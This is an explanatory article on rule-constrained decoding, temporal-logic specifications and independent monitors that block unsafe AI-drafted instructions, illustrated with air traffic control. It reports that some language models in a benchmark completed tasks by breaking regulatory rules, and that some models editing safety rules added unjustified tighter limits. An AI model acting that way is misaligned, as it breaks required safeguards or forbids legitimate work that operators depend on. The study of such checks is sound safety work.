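# Rule-constrained decoding and safety monitors for language models that issue safety-critical instructions

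## Where a rule can stop a language model's instruction

In rule-constrained decoding, a language model generates text while a program removes, at every step, each possible next word that would break a formal rule. An independent safety monitor is a separate system that examines the finished text, or its predicted effect, and can block it. Both address the risk that a language model will draft a wrong instruction and that somebody will be hurt when a person or machine carries it out. Such instructions include air traffic clearances, robot commands, switching orders for power grids and directions for giving medication.

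### Safety-critical instructions and formal procedures

An instruction is safety-critical when carrying it out in the wrong circumstances can injure or kill people before anyone can correct it. Luvini, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control*, reconstruct two well-documented aviation cases from the official investigation reports. At Lexington in 2006, the crew of Comair flight 5191 was cleared to taxi to runway 22 but tried to take off from the shorter, unlit runway 26 and overran it, killing 49 of the 50 people on board. Over Überlingen in 2002, two aircraft on crossing tracks collided at the same level, killing all 71 people on board. In the last minute, the controller's standing instruction required one crew to descend while their cockpit's collision-avoidance system commanded a climb. The radio transcript alone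 does not show what went wrong there, and a check on wording would have passed the descent instruction, because the circumstances made it dangerous.

A formal procedure, in the everyday sense, is a fixed set of rules about who may order what, in which words, in what sequence and under which conditions. For air traffic control, the central document is Doc 4444 of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets out the procedure and the phrases. Under Doc 4444, a clearance authorises an aircraft to proceed under stated conditions, while an instruction directs the pilot to take a specific action, such as flying a heading or taking up a level (an assigned vertical position, such as flight level 120). Both are instructions in ordinary English, and either can put an aircraft where it should not be. The pilot must repeat the safety-related parts to the controller, who listens for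 discrepancies in this readback. Doc 4444 is prose written for trained people, and translating such prose into a language that a program can check is a separate task.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses AI in an advisory role in air traffic management. Its SMART system forecasts congestion and recommends routes to traffic managers, who decide whether to follow them, as the head of the company that builds it explains in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*. SMART has covered all 22 en route centres since 10 November 2026. But on 1 December the FAA's head told lawmakers that the agency was still validating the tool and that controllers keep authority over separation, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. The controllers' authority implies that SMART issues no clearances.

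### A runway, two aircraft and three rules

The following situation is an invented simplification. An assistant built on a language model drafts clearances for an aircraft with the call sign A1, which is waiting to depart. A second aircraft, B2, occupies runway 22. The procedure has three rules:

- The call sign comes first in every transmission.
- Nobody receives a take-off clearance for an occupied runway.
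- Nobody receives a second level instruction until the pilot has read back the first.

Real procedures have more conditions and exceptions, and real controllers follow some of these rules less strictly. In the flight transcript discussed below, the human controller opens one transmission with "Thank you" and omits the call sign from another. The readback rule is the closest to an actual text, because Luvini and colleagues derive a rule of the same form from Doc 4444.

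The three rules require different information to check. The call-sign rule requires only the words of the draft. The runway rule also requires B2's position, because "A1, runway 22, cleared for take-off" is a perfectly formed sentence that could kill people if B2 is on the runway. The readback rule requires a record of what the controller and the pilot have said so far.

### How a model produces an instruction

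A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. From all the text so far (the operator's directions, the earlier radio calls, the beginning of its own reply) the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which the operator sets. Values below 1 shift probability towards the tokens that were already likely. The program then samples the next token, meaning that it draws one at random according to these probabilities, and appends it to the text. It repeats the calculation until the model produces a token that marks the end.

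Many systems trim the list of possible next tokens before drawing one. In nucleus sampling, the program keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, discards the rest and rescales. This does not reliably block illegal tokens, because they can be quite probable. Suppose, with invented figures, that the assistant has written "A1, runway 22," and at temperature 1 the model gives "hold" a probability of 0.80, "cleared" 0.15 and "expect" 0.05. At temperature 0.8 these become roughly 0.87, 0.11 and 0.03. With a threshold of 0.95, the program discards "expect", the beginning of a harmless remark about a delay, and keeps "hold" and "cleared". The illegal "cleared" then has about an 11 per cent chance of being drawn.

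Setting the temperature to zero makes the output repeatable, because the program always takes the top candidate, but it does not help with this problem either. If "cleared" is the top candidate, the assistant will write it every time.

The draft is only text in memory until it leaves the system as an instruction, whether a speech synthesiser transmits it, a data link delivers it, or a controller reads it aloud. Deleting it before then causes only a short delay. Afterwards the only remedy is a second, correcting instruction, and the aircraft may already be rolling. If the system sends each word to the radio as soon as the model produces it, there is never a complete draft to check before transmission begins. Short radio calls give designers little reason to do this, because whole replies arrive quickly. In the air traffic study described below, the median time per reply ranged from 0.26 seconds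 for the fastest model to 1.74 seconds for the slowest.

### The places where a rule can act

A rule can first be applied before generation starts. Developers can train a model on examples that follow the rule, or reward it for following the rule, and an operator can write the rule into the prompt, the text that the model receives before the pilot's call. Training changes the model's parameters and a prompt changes its input, but both affect the output by changing its probabilities. A good prompt might lower the probability of "cleared" from 0.15 to 0.01 while B2 is on the runway. The probability might even fall below the nucleus cut-off, which would make the word impossible in that one context. But the cut-off is unrelated to the rule, and no step checks the output against the rule and rejects it if it breaks the rule.

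The next place a rule can stop an instruction is inside the generation loop. After the model computes the next token's probabilities and before it samples one, a program can set the probability of any token that would break the rule to zero, which is called masking. If "cleared" would break the rule, it cannot be generated, however high its original probability was. The last place is between the finished draft and its release, where an independent monitor can compare the whole sentence with the runway picture and veto it.

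Only masking and the veto can block an output. Both depend on a correctly written rule and correct information about the runway, so neither guarantees safety. A prompt can only make an unsafe output less likely, and this difference matters most for systems that run all day. If a prompted model clears an aircraft onto an occupied runway in only one draft in a thousand, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such error in a thousand drafts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. A stronger model would lower the rate further, but showing that the rate is zero would require something other than a prompt.

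### What prompts achieved in a test with real pilot calls

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, August 2026) tests how far prompting gets in practice. Nine language models each played the controller for a real sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay. A Cessna, call sign 715 Mike Tango, left Palo Alto, crossed the busy airspace around San Francisco and Oakland, and came back. The researchers transcribed the radio exchange by hand and gave each model the 36 pilot calls in order. The model answered each call as air traffic control, and its answers were included in the conversation for the next call.

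The researchers wrote five prompts, each stricter than the last, and ended all five with the same short block on phraseology. A pilot read the replies to the first three and picked out the wrong or invented transmissions, which the researchers turned into prohibitions and counter-examples for the last two. They made the fifth prompt (P5) excessive on purpose to test whether a prompt can be too specific, so it is not their best attempt at a rulebook.

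In half of the runs, the researchers also included a full transcript of a different flight in the prompt as a worked example. Independently of that, in half of the runs they replaced the model's earlier replies with what the real controller had said. With three repetitions, this came to 540 conversations and 19,440 replies. They sampled replies at a temperature of 0.8 and a nucleus threshold of 0.95, with at most 256 tokens per reply.

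The table gives ROUGE-L scores for the runs with a worked example, measuring how closely the replies matched the human controller's. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when more of the same words appear in the same order.

| Prompt | What it contains | Model's own earlier replies | Real controller's earlier replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | The role of controller, standard phraseology | 0.244 | 0.244 |
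| P2 | Airport, active runway, frequencies; no invented weather | 0.243 | 0.230 |
| P3 | Priorities: safety, separation, traffic flow | 0.243 | 0.224 |
| P4 | Strict format, list of permitted frequencies, wrong and right examples | 0.216 | 0.238 |
| P5 | A script of pilot calls and required answers, further prohibitions | 0.159 | 0.224 |

Several different transmissions can be right at the same moment, so similarity to one human controller is a crude measure. The researchers therefore had another language model, GPT-5.5, rate 4,500 of the replies from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. Averaged over all prompts, the replies scored about 4.1 for both call-sign handling and brevity, but only about 2.1 for operational correctness. The best model, GPT-5.4, reached 2.86 on correctness. These scores favor the models because GPT-5.5 rated only the 25 replies in each configuration that most resembled the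 real ones. But GPT-5.5 also rated more harshly than a human expert, who scored 180 of the same replies at 3.79 on correctness, compared with GPT-5.5's 2.89. The expert saw GPT-5.5's scores while rating, and there was no second expert, so the agreement between the two (a rank correlation of 0.67 on overall quality) is probably somewhat inflated. Both gave correctness the lowest or nearly the lowest score of the seven criteria.

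The bare reply "Roger." is the error that most clearly survived the strictest prompt, P5, which forbids it wherever the pilot's call clearly requires an operational instruction. Ghazanfari and colleagues found that replies under P5 still shrank towards "Roger." in those cases. Each such reply made the next more likely, and scores fell within the first ten calls. When the conversation history contained the real controller's words, most of the loss disappeared for all nine models. A rule that works only when the earlier conversation is sound gives weak protection, because the rule is needed when that conversation has gone wrong.

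The rules themselves are partly at fault. About half of the scripted answers in P5 are the single word "Roger.", and some entries conflict. When the pilot confirms the order to "ident" (to make the aircraft stand out on radar), one line requires "Roger." and another requires the clearance into San Francisco's airspace. The paper's illustration of the loop shows a similar conflict. After the pilot reads back an altitude limit, P5's script prescribes "Roger.", but the real controller ended radar service and sent the aircraft on to Hayward tower. When the model worked from its own earlier replies, it answered "Roger." and missed the handoff. With the true history, it gave the handoff correctly. If the illustration comes from P5, as the discussion around it suggests, the model followed a line marked "must" in the first run and gave a better answer by departing from it in the second. Nothing in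 a prompt reveals such a conflict or determines which line takes precedence.

Other replies in the study are plainly dangerous. Gemma-2-9B told an aircraft still in the air to taxi to the run-up area. Qwen2.5-14B sent the same aircraft to a ground frequency of 121.2, which is not on the permitted list in either P4 or P5. Ghazanfari and colleagues do not state which prompts produced these two replies or break the judge's scores down by prompt, so neither case proves that a written prohibition failed. The study also covers only one flight in one airspace, with a recorded pilot who could not object to a strange answer.

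The researchers attribute the low correctness scores to the models' lack of information that no prompt can supply, such as live traffic and current weather. They recommend keeping current models outside the control loop, where they could still be used for tasks such as drafting routine transmissions. The assistant at runway 22 can lack information in the same way. An operator can write "never clear an aircraft onto an occupied runway" at the top of the prompt, but the model cannot apply that rule unless something also tells it that B2 is on the runway. A masking program or a monitor without that information would also let the clearance through.

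## Writing a procedure as rules a machine can check

A program can block a clearance for breaking a rule only if somebody has written the rule in a form the program can evaluate. A procedure written this way is a specification, and a program can check an output against it given the facts that the rules refer to. Specification languages differ in what they can express, and the more expressive ones generally take more computation to check, so it makes sense to write each rule in the least expressive language that can state it.

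### Fixed phrases and nested structures

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. It reads symbols one at a time, and each symbol moves it along a transition to another state or back to the same one. If the current state has no transition for a symbol, the automaton rejects the input. Two states are enough to check that the call sign comes first. The first state has a transition only for a call sign, which leads to the second state, and the second state has a transition back to itself for every word. This automaton rejects "Cleared for take-off, A1" at the first word. A larger automaton can check standard phraseology, with each approved phrase as a path through its states.

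A finite automaton remembers only which state it is in, so it cannot match structures that nest to an unlimited depth. A context-free grammar can describe these structures because it lets a phrase contain another phrase of the same kind. To check such a structure, a program needs a stack, a memory that returns the most recent item first. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues give the example of a system that must respond to a failure by undoing all its earlier actions in reverse order. A switching procedure for a power grid could contain such a rule. No finite automaton can check it, because the number of actions to remember has no upper limit.

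Language models usually need a grammar when their output must follow a data format that nests brackets inside brackets. Luvini and colleagues use a language model to turn radio calls into structured records, and constrain its output with a grammar for JSON, a common format of this kind. None of the three rules for runway 22 needs nesting.

### Order, deadlines and measurements

The runway and readback rules concern events, so a program must check them against a trace, the time-ordered record of instructions, replies and observations. Luvini and colleagues use traces in which each entry holds a time in seconds and the statements true at that time. In one example, the controller tells flight AZA545 at second 0 to descend to flight level 120, the crew reads this back at second 8, and surveillance shows the aircraft descending at second 20.

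Temporal logic adds a few operators to ordinary logic so that a formula can refer to other positions in the trace:

- G p: p holds now and at every later position.
- F p: p holds now or at some later position.
- X p: there is a next position, and p holds there.
- p U q ("until"): q holds now or later, and p holds at every position before that.
- p W q ("weak until"): the same, except that q may never come, in which case p holds to the end.

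With ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", the runway rule becomes:

G( clear(a, r) → ¬occupied(r) )

Here clear(a, r) is true at the moment the assistant clears aircraft a for take-off on runway r. A program can check the rule at each moment separately, without memory. To check the readback rule, it must remember only whether each aircraft has a level instruction still waiting for its readback. An automaton for each aircraft stores this as one of two states, "free" or "waiting". A level instruction moves the automaton from "free" to "waiting", a correct readback moves it back, and the "waiting" state has no transition for a second level instruction.

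Any rule that can be written in temporal logic over finite traces can also be written as a finite automaton. Basin and colleagues convert any such formula into an automaton, although the number of states can grow exponentially with the formula's length. Formulas have the advantage of being short and close to the rulebook's wording.

Metric temporal logic adds deadlines. If the procedure gave the pilot 30 seconds to read back an instruction, the formula would contain F≤30, meaning "now or within the next 30 seconds". Signal temporal logic adds measured quantities. An invented separation rule could be G(h ≥ 5 or v ≥ 1000), where h is the horizontal distance between two aircraft in nautical miles and v is the vertical distance in feet. Tools for this logic can also calculate the margin by which a trace satisfies or breaks a formula, so a monitor can use them to warn before the limit is reached.

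### Five patterns for air traffic obligations

Luvini and colleagues cover eight families of ICAO obligations with five formula patterns. In the table, α and β stand for simple statements without temporal operators, and δ is a number of seconds.

| Pattern | Formula | Plain reading | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | G(α → β) | Whenever α holds, β holds at the same moment. | An aircraft on a runway has an authorisation for it. |
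| Precedence | ¬α W β | α does not happen before β. | No landing before a landing clearance |
| Bounded response | G(α → F≤δ β) | β follows every α within δ seconds. | The pilot reads back a descent instruction within 30 seconds. |
| Pending response | G(α → ¬X¬(¬α W β)) | After α, no further α happens until β. | No second descent instruction before the readback of the first |
| Bounded prohibition | G(α → ¬F≤δ β) | For δ seconds after α, β does not happen. | No descent after the collision-avoidance system has commanded a climb |

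The precedence pattern uses the weak until because an aircraft that never lands needs no landing clearance. With the ordinary until, its trace would count as a violation. The first clearance satisfies the formula for the rest of the recording, so an aircraft that lands twice would need a version of the pattern that resets after each landing.

In the pending-response pattern, ¬X¬ means "at the next position, if there is one". It keeps the program from reporting a violation just because the recording stops right after an instruction. The readback rule for A1 uses this pattern, where α is any level instruction to A1 and β is the correct readback of the outstanding instruction.

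According to Luvini and colleagues, ICAO's texts set the obligations but only one of the deadlines, the five seconds a crew has to respond to a resolution advisory (the cockpit collision-avoidance system's command to climb or descend). The researchers chose the other deadlines, including the 30 seconds for a readback, and they name statistics on pilots' response times as the basis for such choices. A readback after 31 seconds therefore breaks their formula but not necessarily an ICAO rule.

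While a trace is still growing, a formula can be true, false or inconclusive. Five seconds after an instruction with no readback, the bounded-response formula is inconclusive because the pilot may still answer in time. It becomes false if the deadline passes without a readback. A formula that begins with G can become true only when the recording ends, because a later event could still violate it.

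### Which rules a veto can enforce

A safety property is a rule whose every violation can be detected at a definite moment and cannot be repaired later. Formally, every trace that breaks the rule has a finite beginning that no continuation can make legal. The runway rule is a safety property because once the assistant has cleared A1 while B2 is on the runway, no later transmission can undo the violation. The term describes a rule's form rather than its importance, so the call-sign rule is also a safety property, even though breaking it may harm nobody.

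A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and any finite trace can be continued in a way that satisfies it. "Eventually answer every request", or G(request → F answer), is a liveness property because even if A1 has waited an hour, the answer could still come. *Defining liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalised liveness and showed that every property of single traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "A1 holds until B2 vacates the runway" combines "A1 does not move before B2 vacates" with "B2 eventually vacates".

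Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, explains why a mechanism that can only block is limited to safety properties. His mechanism watches a system's steps and stops the system when the next step would break the policy. Three restrictions follow:

- The mechanism sees only the execution in front of it, so that execution alone must determine whether the policy holds.
- It cannot see the future, so it cannot let an illegal beginning pass in the hope that a later step will repair it. The system might stop before that step.
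- It must reject a bad execution after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties. "Eventually answer every request" fails the second condition because a trace with an unanswered request is illegal if it ends there but legal if an answer follows. Stopping the assistant at that point would prevent the answer.

The mechanism also cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A violation is visible at a definite moment, but the mechanism cannot stop time from passing. Basin and colleagues therefore separate actions that a mechanism can prevent from actions that it can only observe. Their first example forbids logging in for three time units after a failed attempt, which the mechanism can enforce by refusing the login. Their second requires a delivery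 within three time units of a request. The mechanism cannot enforce this rule by blocking actions, because the violation occurs when time runs out.

An assistant that writes the controller's side of the radio exchange controls only its own transmissions. By Basin and colleagues' test, blocking those transmissions can enforce only two of the eight ICAO rule families. One forbids an immediate descent instruction during an active resolution advisory, and the other forbids a second instruction before the readback of the first. The remaining six concern what pilots say or what aircraft do. A program can detect violations of these six and raise an alarm, but blocking the assistant's transmissions does not prevent them.

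Whether a rule is enforceable can depend on its wording. If the program knows where B2 is, it can enforce "Never issue a take-off clearance for an occupied runway", because issuing the clearance is the step that breaks the rule. It cannot enforce "No aircraft holds a take-off clearance while another is on the runway", because B2 could break that rule by taxiing onto the runway after A1 has received its clearance.

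Basin and colleagues also show that the more expressive the policy language, the harder it can be to determine whether blocking can enforce a policy. For finite automata and for temporal logic without deadlines, an algorithm can determine this and, if the policy is enforceable, build the program that enforces it. With deadlines, an algorithm can still determine enforceability but may need exponentially more memory. For pushdown automata, the stack-based machines that correspond to context-free grammars, no algorithm can determine it in every case.

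### Inserting and replacing instructions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker compare two kinds of monitor in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. A truncation automaton either accepts an action or halts the program, so it enforces only safety properties. An edit automaton can also suppress an action and insert one of its own. They prove that edit automata can enforce some liveness properties and some properties that are neither safety nor liveness. Edit automata can also enforce every safety property that a program can compute, except a rule that treats everything as a violation, which no monitor can enforce. To count as enforcing a policy, either kind of monitor must ensure that the resulting actions always obey the policy and must preserve the meaning of any sequence that was already legal.

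If the assistant leaves A1's request unanswered, an editing monitor could transmit "A1, hold position". This satisfies the rule that requests must be answered if the formula counts any reply as an answer, even though A1 is no closer to departing. The monitor could also replace an illegal take-off clearance with the same instruction.

The drawback is that the monitor now issues instructions too, and these can be wrong. For example, "hold position" is harmless to an aircraft waiting beside the runway but useless to one about to land. The monitor also cannot insert a pilot's readback, because the readback is meant to show what the pilot heard.

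A program can enforce some "eventually" rules within a single draft without inserting any text. Nobody acts on a half-written sentence, so the program can keep the model from ending the sentence until a required element, such as the runway number, has appeared, but it cannot make the model produce a sensible number.

### Errors between the rulebook and the formula

All of these results assume that the formula states the procedure correctly. If it doesn't, the program will reliably enforce the wrong rule. Schneider gives the example of a policy that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The formula is right only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message, including some that are deep in the system. Similarly, clear(a, r) must cover every wording that a pilot would take as permission to take off. If it covers "cleared for take-off" but not "cleared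 for immediate take-off", the program won't check the second phrase.

Ordinary words can also be ambiguous. Suppose B2 has left runway 22 and A1 has lined up on it. A1 now occupies the runway, so the formula given earlier forbids the clearance A1 is waiting for. The author meant "occupied by another aircraft" and has to write that. The author must also decide whether B2 occupies the runway when its nose is on the taxiway but its tail is still on the runway.

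A formula can easily omit an exception that the procedure allows. In the representative form that Luvini and colleagues print for repeated instructions, α and β both name the same level. If the controller says "descend flight level 120" and the pilot reads back 130, the controller is expected to correct the error under Doc 4444. But the formula forbids repeating the instruction before a correct readback, so it would forbid this correction unless the vocabulary records corrections as a different event. A new instruction to descend to flight level 100 would not break the formula, because it names another level. The rule for A1 was meant to forbid that instruction, so α in that rule must include every level instruction.

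A procedure may also leave a decision to the controller. If it permitted a clearance whenever the controller reasonably expected the runway to be clear in time, the formula's writer would have to replace "reasonably expected" with something measurable, such as a limit on B2's distance from the exit. The writer would have to choose that figure, as with the 30-second readback limit.

Rules that are sound separately can conflict. One of the ICAO families requires an aircraft to start descending within a set time after the pilot has read back a descent instruction. Another forbids descent for a period after an advisory to climb. A crew that receives the advisory just after the readback, before starting to descend, may be unable to obey both. ICAO's procedures give the advisory priority, but a program follows that priority only if someone writes it into the formulas. Luvini and colleagues include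 some exceptions, such as lifting the ban on descent if a later advisory reverses the first.

Rulebooks also change. In the same researchers' reconstruction of the 2006 Comair accident, one formula flags the take-off clearance because it named no runway. ICAO's current procedures require the runway number, but that requirement was not in force at the time.

Schneider recommends looking for such errors by deriving consequences from the formalisation, running it on scenarios, or turning it into a prototype and watching how it behaves. A scenario in which A1 has lined up and asks to depart would expose the mistake about "occupied". These methods depend on somebody thinking of the right scenario.

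### Language models as editors of safety rules

Language models could take over some of this work. Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop*, tested them on a rule that no longer matched the behaviour of a simulated driving controller, which had to stay in its lane. The rule used inputs such as speed and distance to predict whether a run would pass, and it was wrong in 27 of 198 runs.

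For each wrong prediction, a program searched for the smallest change to the inputs that reversed the outcome. The language model received both cases, the old rule and a grammar, and proposed a revision. The program then checked the revision against the recorded runs and the other rules. In the paper's worked example, the rule predicts a pass when the car ahead is closer than 5.0 units. A run at 4.2 fails, a run at 4.0 passes, and the model lowers the limit to 4.1. The new limit fits both runs, but the runs do not explain why a shorter distance should be safer. The revised rule also still predicts a pass when the cars are almost touching.

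All eight model variants reduced the mismatches to zero. The same 198 runs had guided the revisions, so this is weaker evidence than a test on new runs would be. The researchers found that the models tended to tighten limits and add conditions without support from the documented operating conditions. For example, a model would turn "x is greater than 0" into "x is between 0 and 8". Expert raters scored how conservatively each model had edited the rule, where 1 was the best score and 0.4 to 0.5 meant unjustified narrowing. GPT-5 scored 0.9 in thinking mode and 0.4 in instant mode.

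The prompt contained the grammar, and the program asked the model again when a revision used symbols outside the permitted vocabulary. But the program had no parser to reject every structural error, and the researchers leave adding one to future work. One DeepSeek variant wrapped its rule in an extra list, which broke the required format. Masking could have prevented that error, but not an invented limit of 8, because a rule with that limit is still grammatical.

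A tighter limit is not always safer. Schneider points out that a stricter policy also enforces the looser one but may forbid acceptable behaviour, and in the extreme case forbids everything. An assistant with an invented limit might be unable to tell an aircraft to abandon a landing. Tightening a limit can also weaken a rule. If "no clearance while B2 is within 5 kilometres" becomes "within 4 kilometres", the program permits more than before. Gaaloul and colleagues studied one rule for one driving system, so they do not establish how often such changes occur elsewhere. They recommend checking every new or tightened limit against the documented operating conditions, even when the model's explanation sounds convincing.

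### Regulations as logical tests

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis*, had a language model write formulas from the regulations themselves. Their benchmark, LogiSafetyBench, draws on a European directive on payment services, the US security rule for health information and a European standard for connected home devices. GPT-5-Mini extracted individual rules and fitted each into one of two templates:

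- ¬((¬P1) U P2): the sensitive action P2 does not happen before the check P1.
- G(P1 → F P2): whenever P1 happens, P2 happens eventually.

The first template matches the precedence pattern, except that P1 must come strictly earlier. A veto could not enforce the second template, but the template works in a benchmark because the tests check finished runs, in which P2 has either happened or not.

A program discarded formulas that referred to non-existent functions. The researchers then reviewed the rest in three rounds and kept only the 73.9 per cent that all of them accepted. A formula rejected under this rule was not necessarily wrong, but about a quarter failed review even though the model had only two templates to fill.

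To create a test, a search program built a sequence of function calls that obeyed the formulas. Song and colleagues then removed the safety steps and had a language model write a user's request from the remaining steps. For example, a request to create a user and grant access omits the identity check between those two steps. The model under test received the request, the function descriptions and the full text of the regulation, and wrote a Python program. It passed only if the program reached the right final state without breaking a formula.

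Song and colleagues ran 13 models on 240 such tasks. GPT-5 was nearly perfect in the financial domain, which has four safety functions. In the smart-home domain, which has ten, it passed 75 per cent of the tasks when the request listed the steps but 28 per cent when the request gave only the goal. Some programs completed the task by breaking a rule, and Gemini-Pro's programs did this markedly more often in the health domain when the request gave only a goal. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. But as with the air traffic prompts, supplying the rules did not ensure that the models applied them.

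The two templates cover only the order of function calls, not the values passed in those calls. They can verify that an identity check came before a bank transfer, but not that the amount was within the limit. In air traffic control, a formula like this could detect a missing readback but still allow an instruction to climb to a level that another aircraft occupies.

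## Masking illegal tokens as the instruction is generated

Once someone has written a procedure as a specification, a program called the decoding checker can enforce it while the model generates the instruction. The checker runs inside the generation loop and masks every token that would break a rule. Several of the papers discussed below call it a "monitor", but it is separate from the independent monitor.

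### The masking loop

Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024), in *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, give the outline that most constrained decoders share:

1. The checker starts in an initial state, before the model has written anything.
2. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary from the prompt and the text so far.
3. The checker tests each token against its current state. The results form the mask, a list of permitted and forbidden tokens.
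4. The program sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly zero.
5. The program rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
6. It draws a token and appends it to the text.
7. The checker updates its state with the new token, and the loop returns to step 2.

The loop ends when the program draws the end-of-text token. The checker tests this token too and permits it only when the text is a complete legal output, so the model cannot stop halfway through an instruction.

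As an invented example, suppose the checker enforces only the approved phraseology. After "A1", the model gives "cleared" a probability of 0.50, "okay" 0.25, "hold" 0.20 and "taxi" 0.05. No approved phrase begins with "okay", so the checker masks it. Dividing the other three probabilities by their sum, 0.75, gives about 0.67 for "cleared", 0.27 for "hold" and 0.07 for "taxi". If B2 is on the runway, the checker has made the assistant more likely to begin the dangerous clearance.

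The program should mask illegal tokens before it trims the list of candidates by nucleus sampling. If the illegal token "okay" had a probability of 0.96 and the threshold were 0.95, trimming first would keep only "okay", and masking would then leave no tokens to sample.

### Completable prefixes and dead ends

If the checker tests only whether the text has broken a rule so far, the assistant can reach a dead end, where no next token is allowed. Suppose the checker now also receives B2's position, and "cleared for take-off" is the only approved phrase that begins with "cleared". Neither "A1, cleared" nor "A1, cleared for" breaks a rule, because neither is yet a take-off clearance. But then the runway rule forbids "take-off" and the phraseology forbids everything else, so the mask leaves no token.

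The checker must therefore test whether each token would leave a completable prefix, an unfinished output that some continuation can still turn into a legal one. Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ChopChop*, write this as a formula. In simplified notation:

completable(w) ⇔ there is a continuation v such that wv is legal

By this test, "cleared" already fails after "A1". With "cleared" and "okay" both masked, "hold" has a probability of 0.80 and "taxi" 0.20.

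Testing only the text so far can also make a checker too strict. Nagy and colleagues give the example of writing a sum of odd numbers with an even total. A checker must permit "1+2" because the 2 may be the first digit of a longer number, as in "1+221", where both numbers are odd and the total is 222. If the next token is a plus sign, the 2 is final and no continuation can make the sum legal, so the checker must reject "1+2+".

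A program that reaches a dead end can delete the last token and try another. This works only if that token hasn't been sent, which is another reason not to transmit words as the model produces them.

### Sound and complete checkers

Nagy and colleagues define two properties of a checker:

- A checker is sound if every prefix it accepts is completable.
- A checker is complete if it accepts every completable prefix.

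The checker that permitted "A1, cleared" with B2 on the runway was unsound. An unsound checker can lead the model into dead ends, but it need not result in illegal output. Nagy and colleagues' algorithm tests the finished text against the rule again before returning it, and this test alone guarantees that every returned output is legal.

An incomplete checker forbids some text that could have become a legal output. If it wrongly masks "hold", the assistant cannot tell A1 to hold position, even when that is the only safe instruction. Nagy and colleagues prove that, under nucleus sampling, any legal output the model could have produced without constraints remains at least as likely when the checker is complete.

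For context-free grammars, a checker can be both sound and complete. For richer rules this may be impossible, and designers then have to choose which property to give up.

### Tokens that do not match grammar symbols

A grammar describes text as a sequence of symbols, such as a number, a bracket or a keyword. A language model's tokens come from a separate process that splits text into frequent fragments, so one token may hold only part of a symbol, such as the first three letters of "cleared", or span several, such as a comma, a space and the word "runway".

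A naive checker permits only tokens that fit entirely within the next symbol. In JSON, for example, it may forbid a token that combines a space with a quotation mark, although both characters are legal there. The model must then write the same text with tokens it would rarely choose, which can affect the rest of its answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues measured this effect on school mathematics problems with answers in JSON. Mistral 7B solved 41.5 per cent without constraints, 30.8 per cent with naive masking and 41.8 per cent with masking that permitted the combined tokens.

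The DOMINO algorithm uses a scanner and a parser. The scanner is a finite automaton that reads characters and recognises symbols. Before generation starts, DOMINO runs every token through the scanner from every scanner state and records which symbols the token would begin, continue or finish. It stores the results in a tree, where tokens that pass through the same symbols share a branch. During generation, the parser follows the tree and removes each branch that the grammar forbids, so one test can exclude many tokens. In a grammar for sums with brackets, for example, the text "(12" can continue with another digit, a plus sign or a closing bracket, so the parser removes the branch for a second opening bracket.

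*Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) uses a lookup table instead of a tree. For each scanner state and token, the table lists the sequences of symbols that could result, including what an unfinished symbol might still become.

Their example shows why the parser must check a symbol before it is finished. Symbol B is an "a" followed by one or more b's, symbol C is an "a" followed by one or more c's, and the grammar requires B and C to alternate, starting with B. The token "aba" finishes a B and starts a new symbol, which must become a C. If the next token is "b", the new symbol can only become a second B, which the grammar forbids. A parser that checks only finished symbols would allow this "b", leaving the model with no valid way to complete the output.

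According to Park and colleagues, earlier engines needed either more than 30 minutes to prepare a grammar or more than a second per token during generation. Their engine prepared grammars about 18 times faster on average than related approaches and computed masks in 5 to 32 milliseconds per token.

### Automata, stacks and derivatives

For a rule that a finite automaton can express, the checker's state is the automaton's current state. Before generation, a program can delete every state that cannot reach a legal ending. Every remaining path leads to at least one legal output, so a token is permitted exactly when the automaton has a path for all its characters from the current state. The program can compute the mask for each state in advance and look it up at each step.

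A grammar with unlimited nesting also needs a stack. In JSON, after an opening brace and then an opening square bracket, the stack records that the square bracket must close first. A finite-state machine with a stack is called a pushdown automaton. Because the stack can grow without limit, no table can hold a mask for every possible stack. Engines therefore compute what they can in advance and the rest during generation.

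Some engines use other parsing methods. XGrammar2, a leading engine, uses Earley parsing, which keeps a running record of all the ways the text so far fits the grammar. For some grammars, parsing time grows in proportion to the length of the text, but in the worst case it grows with the cube of the length.

A checker can also use derivatives. The derivative of a language with respect to some text is the set of endings that would complete that text legally. Suppose the approved phrases are "A1, hold position" and "A1, cleared for take-off". The derivative after "A1, cleared" contains one ending, "for take-off", and the derivative after "A1, okay" is empty. A prefix can be completed legally exactly when its derivative is not empty, so the checker tests a candidate token by taking the derivative with respect to the text so far plus that token. If a grammar has infinitely many outputs, the checker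 cannot list the endings, so it computes a new grammar that describes them.

### From form to meaning

A grammar can permit text that makes no sense. In Nagy and colleagues' experiments, a model constrained only by a grammar had to rewrite a small program in an equivalent form. It wrote "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program using explicit variable", which the grammar accepted as a chain of function calls.

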